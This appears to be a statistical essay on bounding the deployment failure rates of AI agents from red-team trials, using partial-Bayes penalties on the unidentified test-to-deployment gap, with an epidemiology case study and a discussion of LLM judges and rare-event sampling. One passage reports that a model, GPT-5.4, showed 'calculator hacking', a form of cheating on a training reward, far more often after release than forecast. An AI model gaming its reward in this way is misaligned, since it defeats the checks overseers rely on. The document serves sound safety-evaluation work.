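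*Sensitivity Analyses for Sparse-Data Problems* (Hamra, MacLehose and Cole, 2013) makes the same kind of conversion for epidemiologists. It recommends a normal prior with variance 1.38 for the log of a relative effect, which means being 95% sure that the relative effect lies between a tenth and ten. It describes the result as ridge regression tuned by prior knowledge. The default relies on long experience that common exposures rarely change the risk of a disease more than tenfold. Safety evaluators have no comparable record of gaps between test and deployment, so they must justify the limits case by case.

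### How much data would justify the claim

Even a plain claim can sound more modest than it is. Greenland therefore also expresses a prior as pseudo-data, the results of an imaginary experiment that would provide the same information. The simplest experiment is a series of coin flips. If n flips come up half heads, the estimated log odds of heads have a variance of approximately

1/(n × ½ × ½) = 4/n

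A normal prior with variance ν carries about as much information as 4/ν flips. For σ = 0.82, the variance is 0.67, so the prior is equivalent to about six flips, three heads and three tails.

For the gap parameter, each coin flip is a recorded event, either a real failure in deployment or a flag in red-team testing. Suppose we watch equal numbers of deployment uses and red-team trials and record every such event. When both kinds are rare, the chance that a recorded event comes from deployment is τ/(τ + q), and the log odds of that chance are exactly θ. The fivefold claim is then equivalent to observing three real failures in deployment and three flags in the same number of trials. At a failure rate of 0.67%, finding three failures would take about 450 uses of the deployed system, all checked without error.

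That seems quite a lot to claim from general knowledge about an AI agent. An evaluator who was 95% sure that the gap was within 10% either way would need a σ of 0.049, equivalent to about 850 failures and 850 flags, or some 127,000 deployment uses checked without error. Greenland (2010), in *Comment*, makes this point about medical experts, whose strong priors can amount to claiming data that don't exist.

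The number of pseudo-observations a prior represents depends on the experiment used for comparison. Hamra and colleagues compare their prior variance of 1.38 to three people in each cell of a two-by-two table, or twelve people, whereas the coin-flip formula gives about three flips. Both are correct, so an evaluator who describes a prior as a number of observations needs to name the experiment.

Pseudo-data can also be used to do the calculation. *Sparse data bias* (Greenland, Mansournia and Altman, 2016) uses a tiny study of childhood leukaemia and fathers' exposure to radiation, in which three of the four cases and one of the twenty controls were exposed. The ordinary odds ratio is 57, which nobody familiar with leukaemia would believe. The paper adds two artificial records, one exposed case and one exposed control, and marks them so that the software doesn't treat them as real children.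 The pair acts as a prior with 95% limits of 1/39 and 39, and the odds ratio falls to 11.6. Giving each record a weight of 4.5 narrows the limits to 1/4 and 4, and the odds ratio falls to 2.4. *Approximate Bayesian logistic regression via penalized likelihood by data augmentation* (Discacciati, Orsini and Greenland, 2015) presents a command for the statistics package Stata that creates such records automatically.

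In the leukaemia study 24 real children pull against the pseudo-records. For the gap θ nothing pulls against them.

### Priors with longer or lopsided tails

Strictly speaking, coin-flip records don't reproduce a normal prior. With u heads and v tails, they produce a prior from the log-F family. If the centre is μ and z = θ − μ + ln(u/v), the penalty is

D(θ) = 2(u + v) ln(1 + e^z) − 2uz

This curve is rounded near the centre, like a ridge penalty, but straightens out farther away, like a Lasso penalty, so large gaps remain more plausible than under a normal prior. Three heads and three tails give 95% limits of 1/5.8 and 5.8, a little wider than the fivefold claim. Greenland and colleagues tabulate the weights that match given limits, and an exact fivefold range takes 3.5 of each, or seven flips. As u and v increase, the prior approaches a normal prior.

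Discacciati and Orsini recommend a lopsided prior, made with unequal numbers of heads and tails, when background information favours one direction. With four heads and two tails and the centre kept at zero, the 95% range for the gap is about a fifth to nine. An evaluator who worries more about hidden failures than about an overly harsh test could use such a prior without moving the most plausible value.

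The weakest commonly used prior in this family adds half a head and half a tail to the data. Greenland and Mansournia proposed it as a default for logistic regression, in a paper that Gelman (2014) quotes, and suggested varying the number of added observations to see how much the penalty's strength matters. The prior's 95% limits are 1/648 and 648. Limits this wide are harmless for a quantity the data can estimate, but as a prior on the gap they would allow a deployment failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 100,000 to certainty. Greenland does not consider uninformative defaults a serious option for unidentified parameters.

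### A judge cannot catch more than every failure

The penalties so far allow both positive and negative values. That suits δ, the part of the gap between test and deployment, but not −ln s, the part due to missed failures, which is never negative. A normal prior centred on a perfect judge would put half its probability on judges that catch more than 100% of failures.

A sensitivity s above 1 is impossible, so an evaluator can rule it out with a one-sided Lasso penalty, which is −2(ln s)/b for s up to 1 and infinite beyond. Even with b = 1, which makes every sensitivity between 0 and 1 equally probable, the penalty on the log scale is lowest at s = 1. The trials contain nothing to move the estimate away from there, so the penalised estimate would be 1, meaning a perfect judge, however gently the penalty rises.

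A better penalty is centred on a believable sensitivity and applies to the log odds of s, which have no upper limit. The evaluator can set it using pseudo-data. Suppose the evaluator considers the background knowledge about the judge as informative as a small test in which the judge caught 7 of 10 real failures. The corresponding log-F prior is centred at 70%, with 95% limits of 40% and 93%. Even this prior may be too narrow. It gives only a 0.5% chance of a sensitivity of 31% or less, and Wang and Gao measured 31% for one judge on records of data leaks. A prior equivalent to 2 catches out of 3 has a similar centre, but its 95% limits are 16% and 99%, and it gives a 10% chance of a sensitivity of 31% or less.

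The penalty on the whole gap can still be symmetric, because θ can be positive or negative. Centring it at zero, as the running example does, assumes that gentler use in deployment will roughly cancel the judge's misses. An evaluator who expected the judge to catch 70% of failures, and expected no difference between test and deployment, would move the centre up to −ln 0.7, or about 0.36.

### Penalise only what the data cannot identify

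The flagged rate q needs no prior, at least when there are flags to count. Greenland puts a prior only on the unidentified parameters and estimates the others from the likelihood. Statisticians call this a partial prior, and the analysis partial-Bayes or semi-Bayes. For a frequentist, it limits priors to the parameters that can't be estimated without them. A committed Bayesian can regard it as a way to save effort by concentrating on the unidentified parameters, where a careless prior does the most harm.

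The reason for the distinction is that a penalty on θ has the same influence after 30,000 trials as after 300, whereas a fixed penalty on an ordinary parameter, as Breheny notes, has a negligible effect in a large enough sample.

Penalising q as well can distort the estimate when failures are rare. Breheny shows that a common penalty on a binomial rate amounts to adding equal numbers of imaginary successes and failures, and that adding two of each gives the Agresti–Coull interval. The method of Lee and colleagues for judge-based evaluations includes almost the same adjustment. But adding two imaginary flags to two real ones raises the estimated rate from 0.67% to 1.3%. The imaginary data pull the estimate towards 50%, which is an implausible flagged rate for a frontier model.

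The companion case, with no flags in 300 trials, is an exception because its likelihood keeps rising as q approaches zero. ln q therefore has no best value, and leaving it unpenalised gives no usable posterior on the log scale. In this case, the evaluator has to either put a prior on q too or report an upper bound.

### The infant-death study

Greenland's main demonstration is the study of antibiotics and sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) from the previous section. It compared 775 infants who died with 797 who did not:

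| | Mother reported antibiotics | Mother reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Infants who died (cases) | 173 | 602 |
| Infants who did not (controls) | 134 | 663 |

The odds ratio is (173 × 663)/(134 × 602) = 1.42 (1.11 to 1.83). Greenland first adds an ordinary prior on this ratio, a normal prior with 95% limits of 1/4 and 4. The limits reflect background knowledge. Antibiotic use among pregnant women in the United States had risen over four decades to a fifth by the time of the study, yet SIDS still affected only a fraction of a percent of infants. An odds ratio of 5 or more would have produced a visible increase in SIDS. The prior barely changes the result, to 1.41 (1.10 to 1.80), because the data identify the association between reported use and death and outweigh the prior.

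But the question was about antibiotics taken, not antibiotics reported. Some mothers forget, and a mother whose child has died may search her memory harder or recall things that did not happen. The table doesn't show how many mothers in each of its four cells really took antibiotics, so the model has four extra unknowns. Greenland gives each of them a ridge penalty:

| Unknown | Centre | 95% limits | Variance | Pseudo-trials |
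|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of controls' mothers reporting no use who did take antibiotics | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.16 | 25 |
| Odds ratio between reported and true use, among controls | 13.5 | 5 to 36 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Odds ratio between true use and death, among mothers reporting no use | 1 | ¼ to 4 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Ratio of cases to controls in how closely reports track true use | 1 | ½ to 2 | 0.125 | 32 |

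The limits come from background knowledge. Earlier research made it plausible that 60% or 80% of women who took antibiotics would report taking them, and that 10% or 20% of women who had not taken them would also report doing so. These figures give odds ratios between 6 and 36, including 13.5. For the last row, Greenland could not predict whether bereaved mothers would report more accurately or less, so the centre is 1.

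With these penalties the odds ratio becomes 1.19, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 3.43. Setting all four unknowns to their centres reproduces the estimate. At those values, 60% of the mothers who reported antibiotics took them, as did 10% of those who reported none. About 164 of the 775 cases' mothers and 147 of the 797 controls' mothers then took antibiotics, which gives an odds ratio of 1.19.

The interval has changed far more than the estimate. It is not much narrower than the prior range of a quarter to 4, despite the 1,572 mothers in the study. Greenland calculates that the conventional sampling variance is only 5.6% of the total. The original interval was narrow almost entirely because the original analysis treated every mother's report as correct.

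Greenland then widens one prior, changing the limits on the third unknown from ¼ and 4 to ⅛ and 8. In simulations from the posterior, the interval is now 0.20 to 6.1 instead of 0.37 to 3.42. When a parameter is unidentified, widening its prior widens the answer almost as much.

The estimate itself is no more secure. *Bayesian Methods for Biostatistical Applications* analyses 1,144 of the same mothers, but puts priors on the sensitivity and specificity of the reports, centred on 60% and 90% and shared by cases and controls. These priors move the estimate away from 1. At those two central values, the odds ratio would rise from 1.31 to 1.74. The analyses disagree because they treat different quantities as equal in the two groups. At its centre, Greenland's prior gives a report the same chance of being true in both groups, which shrinks the association. Equal error rates instead imply that reporting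 errors have made the association look weaker than it is. Neither assumption is absurd, so an evaluator should be wary of a corrected estimate that depends on which unknown received the penalty.

Researchers had checked medical records for antibiotic prescriptions for the remaining 428 mothers. Among the mothers of cases, they found a prescription for 57% of those who had reported taking antibiotics and 11% of those who had not. Among the mothers of controls, the figures were 64% and 9%. These percentages are close to the centres of Greenland's priors, but Greenland had co-written the earlier study of the records, so the agreement is not an independent test. Adding the four penalties changes the records-based estimate only from 1.21 (0.79 to 1.87) to 1.20 (0.81 to 1.77). The records therefore contribute much more information than the priors do, provided they show what each woman took, which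 has not been tested.

### Whose belief is it?

One objection is that a penalty brings subjective belief into what should be a measurement. Two evaluators with the same 300 transcripts could choose different scales and publish different failure rates, and neither could use the transcripts to show that the other was wrong.

Greenland accepts that the results depend on the prior, but argues that the conventional analysis has one too. Reporting 1.42 (1.11 to 1.83) as the effect of antibiotics requires certainty that every mother reported correctly, which Greenland calls "an extreme prior which no one holds". *Comment* calls fixing an unknown at a constant such as zero the most aggressive kind of modelling, because the unknown then drops out of the model and people forget about it. In nutrition research, for example, analysts often relate disease to the nutrients calculated from people's diets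 and leave out the foods themselves, which assumes that a food has no effect beyond its measured nutrients. Greenland suspects that the resulting overconfidence helps explain why clinical trials have so often contradicted the field.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that θ = 0 is the objective choice, but it is less satisfying for a regulator who has to compare reports from several developers. A shared convention, even a false one, leaves developers little room for manoeuvre, while a penalty lets them choose a flattering centre or a conveniently small scale. As a partial remedy, Greenland and colleagues suggest making the prior range so wide that readers who disagree about the details would all give it at least 95% probability. They distrust ranges based only on expert opinion, because experts tend to be overconfident, and they advise choosing the wider range when in doubt. A sceptical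 regulator can also use the pseudo-data to ask a developer what evidence justifies a penalty equivalent to 850 deployment failures.

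## Fit the model and read the interval

Once the evaluator has chosen a penalty, fitting the model means finding the values of q and θ that make the total of misfit and penalty as small as possible. For the red-team trials, this total is

−2 ln L(q) + D(θ)

The first term contains only q and the second only θ, so the evaluator can minimise them separately. The misfit is smallest when q equals the observed share of flags, k/n, and the penalty is smallest at its centre μ. The penalised estimate of the deployment failure rate is therefore

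τ = (k/n) × e^μ

The formula includes neither the scale nor the shape of the penalty, so Ridge, Lasso and log-F penalties all give the same answer, whether strict or lenient. With 2 flags in 300 trials and a centre of zero, that answer is 0.67%, which is what the evaluator would have reported by assuming θ = 0.

### Why the estimate does not move

Penalties usually do change estimates. Suppose a separate study had measured the gap directly and found a value g with variance v. Under a ridge penalty, the estimate would be a weighted average of the measurement and the centre:

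θ = (g/v + μ/σ²) / (1/v + 1/σ²)

A precise study has a small variance v and pulls the estimate towards g. As v grows, the estimate moves back towards μ, and when v is infinite the estimate equals μ for any σ. The 300 trials are equivalent to a study with infinite variance, because their profile likelihood for θ is flat. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) applies the old saying that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" to this situation. A prior makes it possible to analyse an unidentified parameter, but the analyst still learns nothing about it from the data.

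The penalised and sharp estimates agree because both have the same centre, so an evaluator should not present their agreement as a sign that the sharp assumption was harmless. If the evaluator expected the judge to catch 70% of failures and moved the centre to 0.36, the estimate would rise to 0.95% entirely because of that expectation.

The penalised estimate is also only one way to summarise the posterior. Gustafson shows that the posterior mean in an unidentified model can be written as an average over the identified part alone. Here, it is the mean of q multiplied by the prior mean of e^θ. For a normal prior centred on zero, the second factor is e^(σ²/2), which is 1.40 when σ = 0.82. So even if the flagged rate were known to be exactly 0.67%, the mean deployment failure rate would be 0.93%. The mean is higher because a deployment rate five times the flagged rate raises the average much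 more than a rate one-fifth as large lowers it. Someone forecasting incidents over 10,000 uses should therefore plan for 93, not 67, although 0.67% is still the median rate.

### Two flags: add the variances

The penalty does change the interval. Since ln τ = ln q + θ, and the trials and the prior are separate sources of uncertainty, their variances add. The variance of ln q is 1/2 with two flags, and the variance of θ is 0.82², or 0.67:

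0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17

The square root is 1.08. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.12, and e^2.12 is about 8.4. The 95% interval for τ runs from 0.67%/8.4 to 0.67% × 8.4, or about 0.08% to 5.6%. The interval under the sharp assumption was 0.17% to 2.7%, a factor of 4 either side of 0.67%.

The penalised fit gives the same interval. For each candidate value of τ, the evaluator moves q away from the best-fitting rate and θ away from the centre in the combination that least increases the sum of misfit and penalty. With a ridge penalty, moving ln τ a distance x from its best estimate increases this sum by at least about x²/1.17. The increase stays below 3.84 when ln τ is within 2.12 of its best estimate, which again gives the factor of 8.4.

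The evaluator can also report that sampling error makes up 43% of the variance and the gap 57%, so even with only two flags, most of the variance comes from the part that the trials cannot measure. The "95%" also has a mixed meaning now. It is a statement about τ for someone who accepts the prior on θ, and it does not guarantee that 95% of such intervals will contain the true rate. Greenland describes results from any single model of this kind as examples of what might plausibly be inferred.

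### No flags: draw, draw and multiply

Adding variances does not work for the companion case, because ln q has no best-fitting value when there are no flags. Simulation does work, and it needs only a few lines of code:

1. Draw a flagged rate q from its posterior. With a uniform prior on q, this is a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution.
2. Draw a gap θ from its prior.
3. Multiply q by e^θ to get one possible value of τ.
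4. Repeat 100,000 times or more, sort the results and read off the percentiles.

The second step uses the prior because the trials have not changed it, though they would change priors placed directly on the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

For 300 clean trials, the recipe gives these one-sided 95% bounds:

| Assumption about the gap | Upper bound on τ |
|---|---|
| No gap (θ = 0) | 0.99% |
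| Laplace prior, 95% within fivefold | about 1.5% |
| Normal prior, 95% within fivefold | about 1.7% |
| Normal prior, 95% within 21-fold | about 4.4% |

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the model's behaviour after release. The last row uses the size of the largest error in that comparison.

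The bounds with a fivefold gap are lower than the figure of about 5% you would get by multiplying the bound on q by five. Multiplying combines an unusually high flagged rate with an unusually large gap, and the two rarely occur together. The simulation weights each combination by its probability.

The Laplace prior gives a lower bound than the normal prior, even though it allows more very large gaps, because a 95% bound depends mostly on moderate gaps, which are less common under the Laplace prior. The Laplace prior gives more probability to extreme failure rates. The probability of a deployment failure rate above 6.6% is about 0.3% with the Laplace prior and 0.2% with the normal one. A regulator who worries about extreme cases should ask for those probabilities as well as the bound.

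We can check the shortcut by running the recipe for the case with two flags. A uniform prior on q gives an interval of about 0.10% to 5.9%, close to the 0.08% to 5.6% from adding variances. The first interval is slightly higher because the uniform prior acts like one extra flag. Greenland made the same comparison with 250,000 draws for the study of antibiotics and infant death, and the two methods agreed closely there too.

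Greenland also gives a variant of this recipe that replaces the first step with a bootstrap, which resamples the original data at random. This variant fails with counts this small. With no flags, every draw of τ would be zero. Even with two flags, about 13% of the resamples contain none, which would put the lower end of a 95% interval at zero.

### When Lasso software reports only the mode

Common software shortcuts for computing intervals give reasonable results with a ridge penalty, but with a Lasso penalty they can remove nearly all the uncertainty that the penalty was meant to add.

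The Lasso is best known for choosing variables, because it sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero. Software applied to the gap would also report θ = 0, but this zero is a property of the posterior mode and doesn't show that there is no gap. In *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019), the same prior produces almost no exact zeros when the analyst draws from the full posterior. For the gap, the posterior is the Laplace prior itself, which with b = 0.54 gives only a 16% chance that the deployment failure rate is within 10% of the flagged rate.

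*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) makes the broader point that the mode and the full posterior can behave quite differently. When most coefficients are zero, the Lasso estimate converges to the true coefficients faster than the full posterior under the same prior. The paper attributes the estimate's success to the geometry of the mode, not to its Bayesian interpretation. The Lasso's good record in choosing variables is therefore no evidence that a Laplace prior describes anyone's uncertainty about a gap.

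Software often calculates standard errors from the curvature of the fitted function at its minimum, but the Lasso penalty has a corner there, so the curvature is undefined. If the software then treats θ as fixed at zero, the interval includes only the uncertainty in the flagged rate and returns to 0.17% to 2.7%.

A different formula can cause the same problem even with a ridge penalty. In the guide *standard errors*, the R package plavaan uses a "sandwich" formula, which combines the curvature of the penalised fit with a measure of how much individual observations influence each parameter. No red-team trial influences the gap θ, so that measure is zero for θ, and so is the standard error. The zero is correct in the sense that repeating the evaluation with the same penalty would give the same estimate of θ every time, but that estimate could still be wrong.

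The third shortcut is to include every value that raises the total of misfit and penalty by less than 3.84. This worked for ridge because 3.84 is the 95% cut-off for a squared normal variable. For a Lasso penalty alone, the condition is

2|θ|/b < 3.84, so |θ| < 1.92b

A Laplace distribution has 1 − e^(−1.92), or about 85%, of its probability in this range. To cover 95%, the cut-off must be 2 ln 20, or 5.99. If the prior puts 95% probability on a gap within fivefold, the shortcut gives limits of 2.8-fold.

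The effect on the final answer is larger than that suggests. Changing q alone can produce a moderately different τ, so the best fit at each τ leaves θ at the corner and does not involve the gap until τ is about 2.5 times the best estimate.

| Method, for 2 flags in 300 | Factor either way | Interval for τ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp assumption | 4.0 | 0.17% to 2.7% |
| Lasso, 3.84 cut-off | 4.5 | 0.15% to 3.0% |
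| Lasso, full posterior | 7.9 | 0.08% to 5.3% |
| Ridge | 8.4 | 0.08% to 5.6% |

The interval in the second row contains about 86% of the posterior, and it is hardly wider than the interval that ignored the gap.

Evaluators can avoid all three errors by using the sampling recipe with θ drawn from a Laplace distribution. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) takes a similar approach to the Lasso, rejecting the bootstrap and building its intervals from a distribution that resembles a posterior.

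### When later data reveal only the total

So far nothing has contradicted the penalty. If the developer learns something about the gap after release, the choice between ridge and Lasso will affect the estimates as well as the intervals.

Suppose people read a large random sample of deployment transcripts and find that real failures are four times as common as the flagged rate in testing. Ignoring sampling error, θ is now known to be ln 4, or 1.39. But two quite different problems could have caused it:

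−ln s + δ = 1.39

The judge may have missed three out of four failures, failures may be four times as common in deployment, or both effects may have contributed. The data identify only their sum, not the size of each.

Suppose the evaluator puts a ridge penalty centred on zero on each part, with variance v₁ for the judge's part and v₂ for the deployment shift. The penalty divides the total in proportion to the variances, so the judge's share is v₁/(v₁ + v₂). With variances of 0.17 and 0.50, the judge's part is a quarter of the 1.39. On the original scale, sensitivity is 71% and failures are 2.8 times as common in deployment as in testing.

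A Lasso penalty rises at a constant rate as each part moves, and the rate is lower for the part with the larger scale. The penalty is therefore always smallest when that part accounts for the whole discrepancy. With scales matched to the same 95% limits, the penalty is 6.0 if deployment accounts for everything and 10.3 if the judge does. The estimate is therefore a perfect judge and a fourfold shift.

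| Which part the evaluator thought less certain beforehand | Ridge estimate | Lasso estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment shift (variances 0.17 and 0.50) | s = 71%, 2.8-fold shift | s = 100%, fourfold shift |
| Neither (equal variances) | s = 50%, twofold shift | Any split between the two |
| Judge (variances 0.50 and 0.17) | s = 35%, 1.4-fold shift | s = 25%, no shift |

All the estimates in the table fit the data equally well. A developer who treated the first Lasso estimate as a diagnosis would keep the judge and look for something unusual in how people use the product. With slightly different scales, the same data would lead the developer to replace the judge.

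In the middle row, the Lasso has no single solution. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that such ties practically never happen when the predictors are drawn from a continuous distribution, but here the two parts enter the sum with exactly the same weight. In a two-coefficient example in *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017), ties occur with probability of about 32%, and each has infinitely many solutions. Software usually prints only one, which can depend on where its search started.

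The full posterior shows the uncertainty about the split better than the mode does. Under the ridge penalties in the first row, the 95% posterior interval for the sensitivity runs from 38% to 100%. Under the Lasso penalties, the mode corresponds to a perfect judge, but the posterior median sensitivity is 68%.

To separate the parts, the developer needs a measurement that depends on only one of them. The developer could run the original judge on the deployment transcripts and have people confirm its flags. If the judge is equally sensitive in both settings, dividing the new flagged rate by the old one gives e^δ. A ratio of 2 would mean that deployment doubles the failure rate and the judge misses half the failures.

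Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error in this way. Their forecasts take real conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating on a training reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the rate after release was 35.2. The gap might have arisen because GPT-5.4's users were having different conversations from those in the earlier traffic, or because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in how its tools behaved.

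The researchers also generated responses to conversations taken from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Comparing these with the original forecast isolated the effect of the change in conversations, and comparing them with the real deployment isolated the effect of the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. In some categories the two errors had opposite signs and partly cancelled, which comparing only the forecast and the outcome would not have shown. The same automated graders scored both sides of each comparison, though, so none of the comparisons can detect failures that the graders always miss.

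### Where more trials stop helping

Returning to the evaluator who has only the trials, the general formula for the interval's factor with a ridge penalty is

exp(1.96 × √(1/k + σ²))

More trials produce more flags and shrink 1/k, but they leave σ² untouched. If the flagged rate stays at 0.67%, the factors are:

| Trials | Flags | Factor for the flagged rate | Factor for the deployment failure rate |
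|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 1.55 | 5.3 |
| 30,000 | 200 | 1.15 | 5.03 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 | 5 |

Running ten times as many trials reduces the factor from 8.4 to 5.3, and another tenfold increase barely changes it. The floor of 5 comes from the fivefold limit that the evaluator put into the prior, not from the trials. An evaluator who started with a 21-fold limit would have a floor of 21.

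The formula also shows that the gap becomes the main source of uncertainty when k is larger than 1/σ², or about 1.5 flags for σ = 0.82. Evidence that the gap is within 2.2-fold would halve σ and narrow the factor for the original 300 trials to just under 5.0. That is slightly narrower than an unlimited number of trials would make it with σ still at 0.82.

### Rare-event sampling

Several methods published in 2026 estimate very low failure rates with far fewer samples than simple counting needs. They help with the first term under the square root.

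Safety training changes the probability a model assigns to each possible next token, the small piece of text that a language model produces at each step. Reichherzer and colleagues use this change to estimate how often a model fails. Their ALE method shifts the model's probabilities back in the direction of its less safe predecessor's until failures are common, then labels one batch of 1,024 outputs. It uses the token probabilities of the failures in this batch to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the shift is removed, and extrapolates to the original model. In tests on short pieces of code, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, which were as low as a few in 100,000. The method needs access to the token probabilities of both models, which an outside evaluator may not have.

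Importance sampling also draws from a model altered to fail more often, but it corrects for the change by weighting each output according to how likely the original model was to produce it. Its main weakness, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), is that the estimate can become very unstable if the altered model rarely produces some type of failure that the original does produce. On one coding task, Reichherzer and colleagues found that none of the original model's failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures. Importance sampling estimated a failure rate about 1% as high as the one found by direct counting, whereas ALE's extrapolation was only 31% too high.

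*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. Its method pauses generation at intervals, groups the unfinished responses, copies those in underrepresented groups, and drops some from crowded ones. Each response has a weight that keeps the total probability correct, so the estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, but the choice affects how many samples are needed. At a rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best groupings needed roughly half as many samples as direct counting, while random grouping needed more than five times as many.

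These three methods estimate how often a model fails on a fixed prompt, as scored by a fixed judge. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) lets the prompts vary, drawing them from a distribution that the evaluator specifies. Its method breaks an event with a probability as low as one in a billion into a chain of more common steps and multiplies the steps' probabilities. The method was tested only on very small models, and it cannot be used to check whether real users' prompts follow the specified distribution.

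For the agent with two flags, a method that doubled sampling efficiency would reduce the factor from 8.4 to 6.6. The benefit can be much greater for the agent with no flags. Learning that its flagged rate is near 1 in 100,000, rather than only that it is below 1%, would greatly lower the estimate of τ if the gap were still within fivefold. But that assumption becomes harder to defend as the flagged rate falls. When tests almost never produce a failure, one type of request that the testers left out could easily make the deployment failure rate a hundred times higher.

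Weighted sampling helps with the judge's part of the gap because people can rescore the stored responses, without generating new ones, if they later decide that the definition of failure was too narrow. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the threshold at which a toxicity score counted as a failure. At the lowest threshold, their best version of weighted sampling gave an estimate within about 1% of a large direct count. Two methods that had altered the model to find the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low.

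### Spending on the gap instead

An evaluator with money left after 300 trials can compare what different purchases would do to the interval. These figures assume that the best estimate stays at 0.67%:

| Addition to the 300 trials | Factor either way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4 |
| Sampling that is twice as efficient | 6.6 |
| 2,700 more trials | 5.3 |
| Evidence that the gap is within 2.2-fold | 5.0 |
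| 300 deployment uses, read without error, with 2 failures | 3.2 |

The last row has the smallest factor because it includes a direct measurement of τ. Two failures in 300 uses would give a factor of 4 on their own, and combining them with the trials reduces it to 3.2. Such evidence is usually available only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened. A limited release or a simulation like that of Williams and colleagues can provide some of it earlier. They also found that public chat records gave weaker but still useful forecasts, so an outside evaluator doesn't need the developer's private logs.

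"Read without error" is also a sharp assumption, like trusting the medical records in the study of antibiotics and infant death. But treating those records as accurate narrowed the interval far more than extra interviews could have. Sampling error made up so little of the variance that any number of new interviews would have narrowed the interval by less than 3% on the log scale.

Checking the judge is another option. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare two ways to use human labels: measuring a judge's error rates, or skipping the judge and labelling the model's outputs directly. They show that running the judge on more outputs never removes the uncertainty about its error rates. In the notation used here, the number of labels needed for direct checking, divided by the number needed to calibrate the judge for the same precision, is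 at best

p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [p√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]²

A ratio above 1 favours the judge. Of 56 pairings of a model with a judge on a text benchmark, only 6 had a ratio above 1, and the highest was 1.45. On a benchmark with images, no pairing had a ratio above 1. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to the ratio, since one judge was right 84% of the time but had a ratio of 0.25.

For a failure rate of 0.67% and a sensitivity of 85%, the ratio is 0.46 if the judge's false-alarm rate is 1% and 4.2 if it is 0.1%. The break-even false-alarm rate is about 0.45%. So a judge can save a lot of labelling on rare failures, but only if it hardly ever raises a false alarm. The formula also leaves out the work of finding real failures to calibrate on.

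Correcting for a judge's errors with too few labels can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether products recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity rested on three labelled items, and the standard correction pushed three of the four corrected rates below zero. One remedy is to fit the labelled and unlabelled outputs together with limits on the judge's error rates, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. A penalty on those error rates would have a similar effect, but with softer limits. With only three labels, the limits or the penalty would largely determine the answer.

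## Choose the scale without looking at the result

For the agent with two flags, the scale σ accounts for more than half of the variance, and extra trials do not reduce that part. In ridge or Lasso regression, software can usually choose the scale because a penalty that is too strict or too loose predicts new data badly. However, Greenland points out that when the parameter is unidentified, the data contain no information that the two popular tuning methods, cross-validation and empirical Bayes, could use to set the scale, so it must be justified from outside the data.

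### Why automatic tuning fails

Cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest, gives every scale σ exactly the same score here. Suppose the evaluator splits the 300 trials into ten groups of 30, fits the model to nine groups and predicts the flags in the tenth. The prediction depends only on the flagged rate q, and the fitted q is the share of flags in the 270 training trials whether σ is 0.01, 0.82 or 10.

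Empirical Bayes picks the scale with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. If g(q) is a prior on the flagged rate and H(θ; σ) is the prior on the gap, the marginal likelihood is

∫∫ L(q) g(q) H(θ; σ) dθ dq = ∫ L(q) g(q) dq

The prior on θ integrates to 1 for every σ and drops out, so the marginal likelihood is flat.

Treating σ as one more parameter in the penalised fit is worse. A normal density includes a factor of 1/σ, which the ridge penalty leaves out because it is constant when σ is fixed. When σ is free, the factor has to be included, and the penalty becomes (θ − μ)²/σ² + 2 ln σ. At θ = μ the squared term is zero, and 2 ln σ falls without limit as σ shrinks. The fit therefore ends at σ = 0, which is the sharp assumption that θ equals μ, whatever the trial results.

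### A prior on the answer makes tuning possible, and misleading

Empirical Bayes does return a number if the evaluator also has a prior on the deployment failure rate itself. Suppose ln τ has a normal prior with mean m and variance v, independent of the gap. Since ln q = ln τ − θ, the evaluator expects ln q to be m − μ, with variance v + σ². The observed value, ln q̂, adds sampling error with variance se². Let d be the distance between the observed and expected values, and V its total variance:

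d = ln q̂ − m + μ

V = v + σ² + se²

Minus twice the log of the marginal likelihood is ln V + d²/V, up to a constant. Its slope is 1/V − d²/V², which is zero when V = d². Solving for σ², and remembering that a variance cannot be negative, gives

σ² = max(0, d² − v − se²)

The estimated scale is zero whenever the result is close to what the evaluator expected. With 2 flags in 300 trials, ln q̂ is −5.01 and se² is 0.5. Suppose the evaluator expected a deployment failure rate of 0.5%, give or take a factor of five, so that v = 0.67, and centred the gap on zero. Then d is 0.29 and d² is 0.08. Subtracting v + se² = 1.17 leaves a negative number, so the fitted σ is zero.

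| Deployment failure rate expected beforehand | d | Fitted σ² | 95% limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.29 | 0 | no gap |
| 0.2% | 1.20 | 0.28 | 2.8-fold |
| 0.1% | 1.90 | 2.43 | 21-fold |
| 0.05% | 2.59 | 5.53 | about 100-fold |

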